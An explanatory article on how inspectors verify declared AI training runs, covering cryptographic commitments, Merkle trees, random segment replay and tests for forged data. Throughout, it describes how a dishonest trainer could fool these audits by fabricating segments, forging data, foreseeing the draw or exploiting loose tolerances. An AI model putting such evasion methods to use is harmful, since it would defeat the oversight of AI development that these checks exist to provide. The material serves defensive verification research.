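# Committing to training checkpoints before inspectors choose which segments to replay

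## Why must the trainer commit before the inspector chooses?

Training a large AI model means running a procedure over a huge body of data, often for weeks, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. A client who pays a cloud company to train a model, or a government that limits what developers may train, gets at most the finished model and a declaration of the code, data and settings that produced it. One way to check the declaration is to repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the computation and see whether the results match. The *trainer* ran the training and must show that its declaration is true, and the *inspector* checks it. (Many papers call them the prover and the verifier.) The check is meaningful only if the trainer fixed its records before learning which stretches the inspector would repeat. The trainer can do this with a cryptographic *commitment*, a short value it publishes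 now that ties it to a longer record it reveals later.

### Steps, checkpoints and replay

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes them in small steps. In each step the software takes one batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones (the loss), works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With W for the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge, the simplest rule is

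W_new = W_old − η · ∇L(W_old)

Practical runs use more elaborate rules, called optimizers, many of which keep running averages of past gradients. The weights alone then don't determine the next update, so a *checkpoint*, the saved copy from which training can resume, has to include more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what its own system saves: the weights, the optimizer's running averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator, and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, the resumed run can diverge from the original even when the saved weights are correct.

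A *segment* is the training steps between two consecutive checkpoints. To *replay* a segment, the inspector loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the same batches in the same order, and compares the result with the checkpoint the trainer recorded at the end of the segment. The *training log* consists of the code, the settings, the ordered batches and the checkpoints.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone could replay any part of the training. The run took 80,957 steps over 400 billion tokens (word fragments), and Gensyn released a checkpoint every 100 steps, which makes about 810 segments. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 data-centre GPUs, so one segment took the whole cluster roughly three quarters of an hour.

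Replay is difficult in practice because two honest runs of the same segment can disagree in the last digits. Computers round after nearly every arithmetic operation, and different chips add long columns of numbers in different orders. Gensyn wrote its own software to force one order on every chip, but the run went about five times slower than it would have with standard optimised code. Other schemes accept small mismatches and have to set a limit on their size.

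*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that checking every training run by replaying all of it would take as much computing as all the original training. Inspectors therefore replay only a sample of segments, so it matters whether the trainer commits to its checkpoints before learning which segments they chose.

### From ownership disputes to compliance

Most of this work builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed for a different problem. In that scheme, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of which data points went into each batch, and a short fingerprint of those data. A verifier loads the weights from one checkpoint, repeats the updates up to the next, and accepts if the recomputed weights are within a set distance of the saved ones. The verifier checks only some of the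 intervals, which in the 2021 version are those with the largest updates.

*Proof-of-Learning* logs were first meant to settle who owns a model. If someone stole the weights and claimed to have trained them, the real owner could produce a log of the training steps that led to them, and the thief was supposed to be unable to fake one with less work than training takes. The logs' second purpose was to catch faulty or malicious workers when a model's owner outsources the training. The scheme already included a kind of commitment. The trainer encrypted and signed the log, and could timestamp it or enter it in a public ledger, so that nobody could copy it and claim to have published first. *Proof-of-Learning* no longer offers a security guarantee, because later researchers constructed false logs that pass its check with less work than honest training, as *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues,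 2026) recounts. Its basic method of logging training and replaying parts of it is still in use.

Checking compliance with rules on training came later, and it is harder for the inspector than settling an ownership dispute. The suspect under a law or treaty is the trainer, who has the true log and may prefer to show a different one, whereas a thief in an ownership dispute never had the log. Shavit adds that if hiding a forbidden model required it, such a trainer might spend more on the forgery than the original run cost. Shavit left the design of a provably secure check for this case as an open problem.

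By 2025 the idea appeared regularly in work on international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists re-running randomly sampled parts of a declared workload as a way to confirm that the workload produces the claimed results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. It says the main drawback is that somebody has to hand over code that a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

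### One run, 29 replays

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments. The trainer computed 900 of them and made up the other 100. In each made-up segment, training from the recorded start checkpoint would not produce the recorded end checkpoint. The inspector can replay at most 29 segments.

Suppose the inspector picks the 29 at random and the trainer had no way to foresee them. The first pick lands on a genuine segment with probability 0.9, and so, near enough, does each later one. The trainer escapes only if all 29 picks miss, which happens with probability of about 0.9^29, or 5%. (The inspector never picks the same segment twice, which helps a little: the exact formula in Xia and colleagues gives 4.5% against 4.7% for the shortcut.) In general, if *s* is the share of segments that the trainer fabricated and *k* is the number that the inspector draws, then

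escape probability ≤ (1 − s)^k

Nguyen and colleagues derived this bound for their own system and tested it on small networks of up to 500,000 parameters. They faked the last part of each training run and replayed 10 random segments. With 30% of a run fabricated, the bound is that at most 3% of cheats escape detection, and between 2% and 4% did, depending on the type of network. With 10% fabricated, the bound is 35%, and 31% to 49% escaped. The highest rate, 22 escapes in 45 runs, was mostly bad luck, because in 21 of the 22 none of the replayed segments was fabricated. In the other escape, the segment in which training stopped partway was replayed, but the allowance for rounding differences was loose enough to let it pass. The bound assumes that every fabricated segment fails when replayed, which can be false if the tolerance is too generous.

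Replaying a random sample of segments also limits only how much of a run can be false. A trainer who tampers with one segment out of 1,000 escapes 29 replays 97% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues raise this objection to probabilistic checks in general, because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). They propose having many volunteers replay different steps until they have covered the whole run, which suits a model whose makers publish everything but seems unlikely to work for a secret one.

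If the trainer learns the 29 numbers before it hands in its log, it can compute those segments properly, put its 100 invented segments among the other 971, and escape detection with certainty. The inspector does the same replays as before and finds 29 perfect matches. If the inspector checks nothing else, the trainer can compute just those 29 segments from made-up starting points and invent all the rest, using about 3% of the computation needed for the full run. Nguyen and colleagues state that their bound holds only if the trainer cannot see the draws before committing the whole run.

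A trainer who can still edit the log after the inspector draws the segments does about as well. On average, three of the 29 chosen segments will be false. The trainer can run the training for those three and replace their end checkpoints with the real results, so that all 29 pass replay. The segments that follow the repaired ones will no longer match the new checkpoints, but the inspector won't replay them unless they were also chosen.

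The escape probability stays at 5% only if the log can no longer change and nobody could foresee the draw. If either condition fails, it rises to 100% or close to it.

### Hashes and commitments

Cryptography can meet the first condition with almost no extra work. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different one. Different files must sometimes share a hash, since there are far more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two that do. A trainer who publishes the hash of a checkpoint is therefore committed to that checkpoint, even if it runs to terabytes and stays in the trainer's building.

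A commitment needs slightly more than this. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares it to a locked, opaque box. The sender puts a value inside, gives the receiver the box, and hands over the key later. Two properties define a commitment.

- *Binding* means that the sender cannot feasibly open the commitment to a different value from the one that went in.
- *Hiding* means that the receiver learns nothing useful about the value until the sender opens it.

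To commit to a message m, the sender usually picks a long random string r and publishes H(m, r), the hash of m and r together. To open the commitment, the sender reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The random string keeps m hidden until then. Without it, a rival who suspected that the trainer had used a certain public dataset could hash that dataset and look for a match.

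Binding depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash. Rotem calculates that if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one with a λ-bit output, someone who evaluates it q times breaks binding with probability at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. For 256 bits and 2^80 evaluations, which would take enormous effort, that bound is about one in 10^29. Real hash functions are not random functions, so the proof does not strictly carry over to them. However, Rotem reported in 2023 that nobody had broken a natural scheme with a proof of this kind. This weak point is minor compared with the others in an inspection.

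Binding protects the inspector, and the 5% figure relies on it but not on hiding, which protects the trainer. Gensyn's run didn't need hiding because the company released its data and checkpoints to everyone, but a state or a company with secrets would probably refuse to take part without it.

### Commit, challenge, open

Rotem's notes illustrate commitments with two students who want to flip a coin over the internet. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob replies with his own, and Alice opens her commitment. The result is 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. If Alice could choose her bit after seeing Bob's, she could get any result she wanted. An inspection of a training run follows the same three steps, with the trainer's log in place of Alice's bit and the inspector's draw of segments in place of Bob's.

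The trainer finishes the run and deposits a commitment to its log. In practice, a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) condenses all 1,000 segments into one value. At this point the trainer knows nearly everything except which segments the inspector will draw. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the trainer knows the task and the rules of the check, controls the hardware and the data, and can depart from the declared training or record checkpoints that don't match what it ran. The inspector holds only the commitment, which is a short string, and knows only what the trainer has declared.

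After the trainer's deposit, 29 numbers between 1 and 1,000 are drawn as the *challenge*. Ideally the trainer and the inspector learn them at the same moment, because a list that existed earlier could leak. Su and colleagues take the randomness from a public source that produces its value only after the deposit. A dishonest trainer can then see whether it is likely to be caught, but it can no longer change the checkpoints it committed to.

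To open the 29 chosen segments, the trainer hands over their start and end checkpoints and batches, with proof that they match the commitment. The inspector checks the match and then replays the segments. In the protocol of Xia and colleagues, a missing opening is grounds for rejection, just as a mismatch is, so that the trainer cannot avoid a check by refusing to open a segment. The other 971 segments can stay closed. Where even 29 are too many to show, Shavit proposes that the trainer open them only inside an isolated cluster of chips that both sides trust, which would report whether the records match the earlier hashes and whether the check succeeded.

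Su and colleagues rightly list binding commitments and unpredictable selection as two separate assumptions, since neither can replace the other. Even with a perfect hash function, an inspection can fail if the inspector's list of segments leaks. It can also fail if the inspector accepts a revised log, even when the segments are chosen perfectly at random.

A commitment does not make a log true. It fixes a false record as firmly as a genuine one, and the inspector still has to find the false one by replay. Xia and colleagues tested this on a language model of 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five, and planted three falsehoods in the log: a wrong loss at step 19, a wrong weight-change size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. Then they sealed the log and drew ten steps at random, with extra weight on steps whose reported numbers looked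 unusual. The first seven that the checking program examined passed. The eighth was step 35, where the log gave a weight change of zero and the replay gave 0.085, so the program rejected the run. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two falsehoods. Training took about six minutes and the random audit about two and a half. The experiment is evidence that committing, sampling and replaying work in practice on a model of that size. However, the same team planted the errors and drew the sample, using randomness from its own machine, so the experiment did not test a trainer who was trying to predict the draw.

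## What exactly goes into the commitment, and how is a segment checked against it?

The trainer's commitment has to include a hash of everything that affects the result of a segment. If the trainer leaves something out, it can still choose that part after it learns which segments the inspector will replay, and one such choice is often enough to make a false segment pass.

### The record of a segment

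*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) gives an early list of what to hash. Berghoff, at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, wanted outsiders to be able to confirm which data went into a network, so that an attacker could not train it on manipulated examples and deny it afterwards. Part of the record covers the whole run: the network's architecture, the loss, the optimizer, the random seeds, the settings, and a hash of every training example. The rest covers one checkpoint: the number of steps so far, the weights, the list of examples used before the next checkpoint, and anything else needed to resume. The trainer combines all of it in a hash tree and signs the root. The inspector can then repeat the whole training run or only a sample of the segments between checkpoints. This idea of checking samples against a hashed record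 is slightly older than Proof-of-Learning.

A record that makes a segment replayable has seven parts.

| Part of the record | What the trainer could do after the draw if this part were missing |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Search for a starting point from which training happens to reach the recorded end |
| Optimizer state | Pick running averages that carry the weights from the recorded start to the recorded end |
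| Random-generator state | Try seeds until the replay comes out right, or blame a mismatch on chance |
| Ordered batches | Make up data that produce the recorded change, or leave out forbidden documents |
| Settings | Adjust the learning rate or the number of steps until the replay fits |
| Code version | Hand over a program with a special case that writes out the recorded weights |
| End weights, with the optimizer and generator state that go with them | Run the segment honestly for the first time and record the result |

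The optimizer state is easy to overlook and gives a forger a lot of freedom. Adam, a widely used optimizer, changes each weight by roughly

change = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's past gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A trainer who can choose m and v after the draw can make the first step move every weight almost as far as it likes, in either direction.

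Jia and colleagues let a trainer keep its dataset private until somebody disputes the log, but only if it publishes a hash of the data in each batch beforehand. Without these hashes, a forger could publish a plausible series of weights first and construct data to fit them later.

Hashing the code stops the trainer from swapping the program later, but the trainer could still have rigged it from the start, for instance by storing finished weights or forbidden data inside it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore limits the length of the declared update program, so that whatever the model learns must come from the logged data.

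### A tree over eight segments

The record of a segment can be short, because it lists hashes of the large files and not the files themselves. For segment i, the trainer computes a leaf:

L_i = H(0 ‖ run identifier ‖ i ‖ salt_i ‖ start ‖ batches ‖ settings ‖ code ‖ end)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins strings end to end. *Start* and *end* are hashes of the full checkpoints on either side of the segment, not only of the weights.

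Suppose the run has eight segments. The trainer computes the leaves L1 to L8 and then hashes neighbours together until one value is left:

- A = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2), B = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4), C = H(1 ‖ L5 ‖ L6), D = H(1 ‖ L7 ‖ L8)
- E = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B), F = H(1 ‖ C ‖ D)
- R = H(1 ‖ E ‖ F)

```
               R
           /       \
         E           F
       /   \       /   \
      A     B     C     D
     / \   / \   / \   / \
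    L1 L2 L3 L4 L5 L6 L7 L8
```

R is the *Merkle root*, and the trainer deposits it together with the number of segments.

The inspector draws segment 6. The trainer hands over the record of segment 6 and three hashes, L5, D and E, which form its *Merkle path*. The inspector hashes the record to get L6, hashes L5 and L6 to get C, then C and D to get F, then E and F to get R. If the result equals the deposited root, the record is the one the trainer committed to. The inspector also hashes the checkpoints and batches it has received and compares the results with the hashes in the record. It learns only three hashes about the other seven segments.

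Doubling the number of segments adds one hash to the path. A run of 1,000 segments needs a path of 10 hashes, because 2^10 is 1,024. At 32 bytes per hash, the path is 320 bytes long. The paths for all 29 segments in the earlier example total less than 10 kilobytes.

The checkpoints are far larger. One for an 8-billion-parameter model, stored at four bytes per number with Adam's two averages for every weight, fills about 96 gigabytes. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) report in *Verde* that hashing a checkpoint of this kind took around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. Hashing 1,001 checkpoints would take one such machine about four hours in total, spread over a training run that lasts weeks on many machines.

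The trainer could publish all the leaves for 1,000 segments in 32 kilobytes, so a tree isn't strictly necessary there. It is more useful inside a checkpoint. The weights of a large model don't fit on one chip, so the trainer splits them into *shards* across many machines. Each machine can hash its own shard, and the shard hashes become the leaves of a second tree, whose root serves as the hash of the checkpoint. No machine has to collect the whole checkpoint, and the trainer can later open a single piece of it. Su and colleagues commit to large arrays of weights this way, splitting them into numbered chunks. The record has to state where the weights were cut, because cutting them differently gives a different root. An inspector who replays on fewer chips must cut the result in the same places before hashing it.

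The size of the pieces also determines how much space the hashes need. Berghoff made each weight a leaf, with 16 children to a node. For a network of 134 million weights, which fill 512 megabytes, the hashes would take about 270 megabytes. With one-megabyte pieces, the leaf hashes take only 16 kilobytes. Berghoff chose wide nodes inside a checkpoint because the inspector needs all of its parts at once. The tree over the checkpoints is binary because the inspector opens only a few of them.

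### Prefixes, index, run identifier and salt

The 0 in front of each leaf and the 1 in front of each inner node prevent one from being passed off as the other. An inner node is the hash of two 32-byte hashes. If a leaf consisted only of a start hash and an end hash, and there were no prefixes, both kinds of input would be 64 bytes long. The trainer could then present the pair L5 and L6 as the record of one segment, with a valid path to the root, so the same root would open to two different lists of records. *RFC 9162*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, uses the same two prefixes to prevent this. Depositing the number of segments also helps, because it fixes the shape of the tree and the length of every path.

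The tree already shows where a leaf sits, as long as the inspector uses the segment's number to work out whether each hash in the path belongs on the left or the right. Writing the index into the record also links the segment to its place in the training schedule. In Su and colleagues' protocol, the published task determines the batch, random seed and learning rate for every step number. Without this link, a trainer could compute one segment honestly and copy it into a hundred positions, and every copy would pass replay.

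A run identifier stops a trainer from presenting records from one run as records of another. Liu and Sharma use a random number that is valid for a single run. But before the deposit, a trainer can still relabel old records and hash them again with little computation. Showing that the computation itself is new would require the run's random seeds to depend on an identifier that the inspector issued before training.

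Each leaf has its own salt, a random string that makes the commitment hiding. Berghoff states that the intermediate hashes reveal nothing about the training data, but without a salt this is true only if nobody can guess the data. A leaf that includes the hash of a secret checkpoint is hard to guess anyway, but a salt adds only 32 bytes and gives protection even if the checkpoint later becomes public. The salt is applied to the leaf as a whole, not to the checkpoint hashes inside it, because the inspector has to compare those hashes from one leaf to the next.

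### Why the trainer cannot open two different records

To open segment 6 to two different records, each with a path that leads to R, a trainer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, called a *collision*. We can see this by comparing the two openings from the top down. Both end by hashing a pair of values to get R. If the pairs differ, they are a collision. If they are the same, both openings contain the same F, and we can compare the pairs that produced F, and then the pairs that produced C, in the same way. If these also match, both openings contain the same L6. The two records are different but both hash to L6, so they are a collision.

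Binding therefore rests on *collision resistance*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same hash. A weaker property, that nobody can feasibly find a second input to match a given one, would not be enough, because the trainer writes the records itself and could prepare an honest and a dishonest version with the same hash before making the deposit. An ordinary computer can find collisions for the old hash function MD5 in seconds, so MD5 is unsuitable. For SHA-256, a generic search needs about 2^128 attempts, and the best published collision attacks work only on versions with about half its rounds.

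### Joining the segments into one run

A log can be false even if every segment in it is genuine. Suppose a log has 1,000 segments, and between segments 400 and 401 the trainer runs the model on forbidden data and updates its weights, so segment 401 starts from different weights than segment 400 ended with. Every segment still passes replay, so an inspector who replayed them all would find nothing wrong.

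The end hash of each segment must therefore equal the start hash of the next. Checking this only at the segments it opens doesn't help the inspector much: with 29 draws out of 1,000, it misses a single break 94% of the time. Su and colleagues have a neater solution. Their trainer commits to one ordered sequence of checkpoints, and a segment is whatever lies between two neighbours in the sequence. The end of one segment and the start of the next are then the same entry, so there is no second copy to falsify. (Nguyen and colleagues note that their own protocol lacks a continuity check, though it would need only the committed hashes.)

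When adjacent segments share endpoints, any jump has to happen inside a segment, and that segment fails if the inspector replays it. A log stitched together from unrelated checkpoints would fail on the first segment the inspector replays. A single jump is still as likely to go undetected as any other single false segment.

Berghoff described an attack in which the trainer reports an ordinary number of steps for one segment but runs many more, feeding in a large amount of poisoned data. Only a replay of that segment would show that the step count is wrong. Berghoff suggested sampling segments with unusually large weight changes more often, but added that an attacker could also falsify a few neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change across them. If the attacker falsified five of 2,500 segments and the inspector replayed 50 at random, the attacker would escape detection about 90% of the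 time.

The link has to cover the optimizer state as well as the weights. Otherwise the trainer could keep the weights at a boundary but replace Adam's running averages to push the model in a chosen direction at the start of the next segment. The replay would start from the same altered averages, so its result would match. Liu and Sharma check that the optimizer state after each update matches the state before the next. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise proposes committing to Adam's averages and linking consecutive steps in a hash chain. Nguyen and colleagues record the optimizer state at the start of a segment but only the weights at its end, so matching the weights between segments would miss this change. Su and colleagues commit to the optimizer state at both ends but treat attacks aimed directly at it as out of scope.

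The first checkpoint must match a permitted starting point. Without this rule, a trainer could do nine tenths of the training in secret and declare a genuine record of only the last tenth. Jia and colleagues worried about a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps and claims that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. They accept an earlier model as a starting point only if it comes with a valid log of its own. For random starting weights, they test whether the values in each layer follow the declared distribution. The test detected training after an average of seven steps on a small image classifier, when the model was barely better than guessing, and after a single step on a larger one. However, it checks only the distribution of values in a layer, not their arrangement. Declaring the seed and the random number generator allows a stronger check, because the inspector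 can then generate the starting weights itself and compare them exactly.

The inspector must also check that the last checkpoint matches the model under inspection. Otherwise, the trainer can present a perfect log of a harmless model and deploy a different one. Su and colleagues, whose protocol covers further training of existing models, also check that any weights meant to stay frozen have not changed. Liu and Sharma have the trainer record a short sketch of the weights at every update, then check whether the finished model matches one of the sketches. Developers often convert a model to lower numerical precision before deploying it, which changes its hash completely. The trainer would have to declare the conversion as a final step that the inspector can repeat.

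### Comparing the replay with the record

Once the hashes and links match, the inspector replays the segment. If the replay runs on different chips, its end weights will probably differ from the recorded ones in the last few digits, and the two hashes will then be completely different. Comparing hashes shows whether two files differ but not by how much, so the trainer has to hand over the recorded end weights for the inspector to measure the difference.

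Nguyen and colleagues use a relative distance:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w stands for the starting weights, w′ for the recorded end weights and ŵ for the replayed ones. The double bars mean straight-line distance, with each weight as one coordinate. If the replay moves the weights by a distance of 2 and ends 0.002 away from the recorded end, e is 0.001. If a lazy forger recorded the starting weights again as the end, e is exactly 1. The inspector accepts the segment if e is below a tolerance δ.

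Nguyen and colleagues set δ by replaying honest segments of the verifier's own run, taking the largest error and multiplying it by ten, with a minimum of 0.0001. On their convolutional network (a common design for images), rounding differences were so large that δ was between 0.05 and 0.84. A δ of 0.84 tolerates a mismatch nearly as large as the whole movement of the segment. The half-finished segment that passed the check in their experiment had 35 genuine steps out of 50, and its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

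Longer segments make the problem worse because small differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured the mismatch as a share of the distance between two models trained separately on the same task. For a small image classifier, the mismatch was about 0.1% when they replayed training one step at a time and about 96% when they replayed the whole run from its first checkpoint. The model from the full replay was therefore almost as far from the original as a separately trained one. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a standard training library, reduced the 96% figure to 57% but made training slower and the model slightly less accurate.

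Any tolerance δ also lets a dishonest trainer shift the weights recorded at the end of each segment by slightly less than δ, in a direction of its choice. The next segment starts from the altered weights, so the shifts can add up over the run, and replaying every segment would not reveal them.

Su and colleagues tried to reduce this room by comparing gradients instead of weights. They compute the gradients at the replayed and recorded ends of the segment, on the same batch, and look at how the differences are distributed across all coordinates. Their limits apply at many points of this distribution, from the smallest differences to the largest, whereas a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. They set the limits from honest replays on ten types of GPU and then tripled them. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, while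 the weight-distance test of Jia and colleagues let some through even with a checkpoint at every step. This is good evidence for the gradient test, but it covers only a particular set of attacks, and Su and colleagues promise to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients.

### Exact replay and the referee in Verde

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, removed the tolerance with RepOps, a library that makes training results identical to the last bit on different GPUs. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in any order or in parallel, but always adds the products within an entry in the same order. Honest replays therefore agree exactly, so the inspector can hash its own result and compare it with the recorded hash without receiving the end weights.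 The check fails if the trainer has altered even one bit.

The fixed order slows training. Training a 1-billion-parameter language model took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU and at 32-bit precision, which is higher than most large runs use. Gensyn's OPEN-1B run later kept a fixed order across its whole cluster.

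Verde uses exact replay to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to two trainers, and if their final models differ, a referee with little computing power has to find out who is wrong. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps. Each trainer sends the referee the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee finds the first hash on which they disagree, and both trainers rerun the 400 steps before it, with a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps before the first mismatch, with a checkpoint at every step, which shows the referee the step where their results first differ. Each trainer reruns about 5% of the job in total.

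One step of a large model is still too much for the referee to compute, so the trainers split it into single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and send a hash of each operation's record, which contains its inputs and outputs. They then open their records for the first operation where the hashes differ. The referee checks these against the declared model and the earlier hashes to see whether either trainer used the wrong operation or input. If both used the same input but report different outputs, the referee runs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A trainer can't change its records between the two stages, because in Verde the hash of a checkpoint is the Merkle root of these operation records.

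The referee is certain to accept the right result only if at least one trainer is honest. Two trainers who collude and report the same false model never trigger a dispute. The client also pays for the training at least twice. An inspection usually involves only one trainer, but an inspector who has replayed a segment could take the place of the second trainer. If the trainer rejects the inspector's finding, the two could narrow the mismatch down to a single operation and let a third party with an ordinary computer decide. The inspector would then have to reproduce the trainer's computation of the segment bit for bit.

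## Does it help to commit to the data before training starts?

So far the trainer has committed only to its finished log, after training and before the draw. It can also commit to its data and settings before the first training step. This earlier commitment guards against a false log whose segments all pass replay.

### A second story about the same model

Suppose a trainer trains a model on forbidden data, ends with the weights W*, and can take as long as it likes before depositing a log. It uses the time to write a log that starts from different weights, lists only permitted data, and still ends at W*. If training on the declared data really does lead from each checkpoint to the next, none of the 1,000 segments is fabricated. The escape probability is then (1 − 0)^29, or 100%, and it would still be 100% if inspectors replayed all 1,000 segments.

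Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a non-uniqueness attack. In its crudest version, the trainer declares that W* was the random starting point and that no training took place. They also describe two subtler versions:

- The trainer picks "random" starting weights that lie close to W*. Statistical tests of the starting weights, such as the one by Jia and colleagues, are loose enough for this to work.
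- The trainer makes up the data. It knows the weights at each checkpoint, so it can add noise to real examples, or reorder them, until the gradient points towards W*.

A trainer can also keep its real checkpoints and replace only the incriminating batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which deals with removing data from trained models, defines this as a game. The trainer wins if it finds a batch d′ without the unwanted data whose gradient is almost the same as that of a batch d with them:

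‖∇L(w, d) − ∇L(w, d′)‖ < ε

One known method exploits the trainer's control over the random sampling of batches.

It is less clear how well this works in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier could easily detect the existing attacks, because they cannot make the gradients similar enough. In theory, infinitely many batches may share a gradient if examples can take any numerical value, but it is harder to find one made of valid examples. This is reassuring if replay is exact, but a rough match may be enough if the inspector has to accept mismatches as large as the 0.84 that Nguyen and colleagues allowed for one network.

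### Fixing the data early

Proof-of-Learning (Jia and colleagues) requires batch hashes, which stop a forger from making up data to fit a log it has already published. But the trainer publishes these hashes only with the finished log, so they don't stop a trainer who synthesizes the dataset first and then hashes it.

Shavit proposed moving the commitment to the start of training, as part of a wider scheme for monitoring AI chips. The chip's built-in software would first record a hash of the settings and training batches. Later, at random moments, it would record a hash of the weights in its memory. The trainer would commit to the data before knowing what weights the training will produce or when the chip will record them, so it couldn't choose data that lead to those weights.

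The chip's record of the weights is essential here. If the trainer only had to deposit a dated hash of its data, it could do the forbidden training in secret, write the second story, deposit a hash of the made-up data, and then pretend to start training. The date would show that the data existed by then, but not that the real training hadn't happened yet.

### A seed that depends on the whole dataset

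Choi and colleagues found a way to tie the data to the run without a trusted clock or special chips. The trainer has to derive the random seed for the run from the dataset itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand )

Here d₁ to d_a are the training examples, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Two public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer is supposed to leave the last examples in this order out of training, which gives the inspector a held-out set. An inspector who has the examples, or only their hashes, can recompute s and check the declared starting weights and order.

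Suppose a forger wants document 17 to help push the weights from checkpoint 400 to checkpoint 401. To design the document, the forger must know the weights at checkpoint 400. The forger changes a few words, which changes the document's hash and therefore s. The generators then produce different starting weights and an unrelated data order. Document 17 probably lands in another segment, and the weights at checkpoint 400 are different too. Correcting the document to fit the new run changes s again, with the same effects.

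The trainer can't compute the starting weights until it has the whole dataset, so the dataset has to be complete before the first step, even if the trainer deposits nothing.

The trainer can choose the number s_rand freely, which lets an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data. It also gives a forger about 4.3 billion seeds to try for each dataset, and the forger can get more by changing the data slightly, such as by adding a space to one document. The scheme's security therefore depends on each attempt being very unlikely to succeed. This is easy to believe for the order of the data, since even 1,000 examples can be arranged in more than 10^2500 ways.

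Choi and colleagues give an informal argument about the starting weights. Swapping units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer with b units has b! such arrangements, or about 10^158 for 100 units. Training doesn't favor any arrangement, so a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. If the arrangements of the final weights lie far apart, a forger would have to try an enormous number of seeds to find one that ends near W*, even with the data sequence held fixed.

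The argument fails for some models. For example, a linear model ends up near the same weights from any starting point, and a network trained on examples whose labels are all zero can always shrink its weights to zero. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which conditions rule out such cases.

They also acknowledge that their reasoning treats the hash function as perfectly random (as does Rotem's bound on breaking a commitment) and assumes that nobody can make examples that push the weights in a chosen direction whatever the weights are. They knew of no way to make such examples in 2023, but they did not prove that none exists.

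The seed also does not stop a trainer from inserting undeclared data between the declared batches while keeping those batches in order. The inspector needs different tests to detect this.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model using the GPT-2 design from 2019. They trained it for 18,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This covered about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gives 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

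Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they define

memorization(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

On average, this value was highest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the example, then slowly fell. The inspector can therefore check whether a checkpoint came from training on the declared data without repeating any training. When run on 1% of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting replays, so the inspector can apply them to every segment.

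To test the declared order, the inspector samples examples from a segment and counts how many show a larger jump in memorization than the median training example. If the declared order is false, each has a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 do so is about 1 in 25,000. The test can identify only which segment an example belongs to, not its exact position, so the trainer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

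A related test estimates an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. Skipped examples should have memorization jumps like those of unseen examples, so about 10% of them should fall in the range that contains the lowest tenth of unseen examples' jumps. If only 5% of all declared examples fall in that range, the trainer can have skipped at most about half of the declared data. A high estimate doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, but the inspector can use it to choose which segments to replay.

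The team then faked several kinds of log:

| What they faked | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| Switched to a different training run after checkpoint 9 | The weights jumped at the switch, and the model showed no memory of the data before it |
| Trained up to checkpoint 5, then blended its weights with the final ones to make the later checkpoints | The loss on unseen examples looked normal, but the blended checkpoints lacked the usual memory of the latest data |
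| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | The test distinguished even small omissions from honest training |
| Added 50% more web text to one segment | The memorization test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far |
| Added 5% more data to one segment, taken from GitHub code | The memorization test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far |
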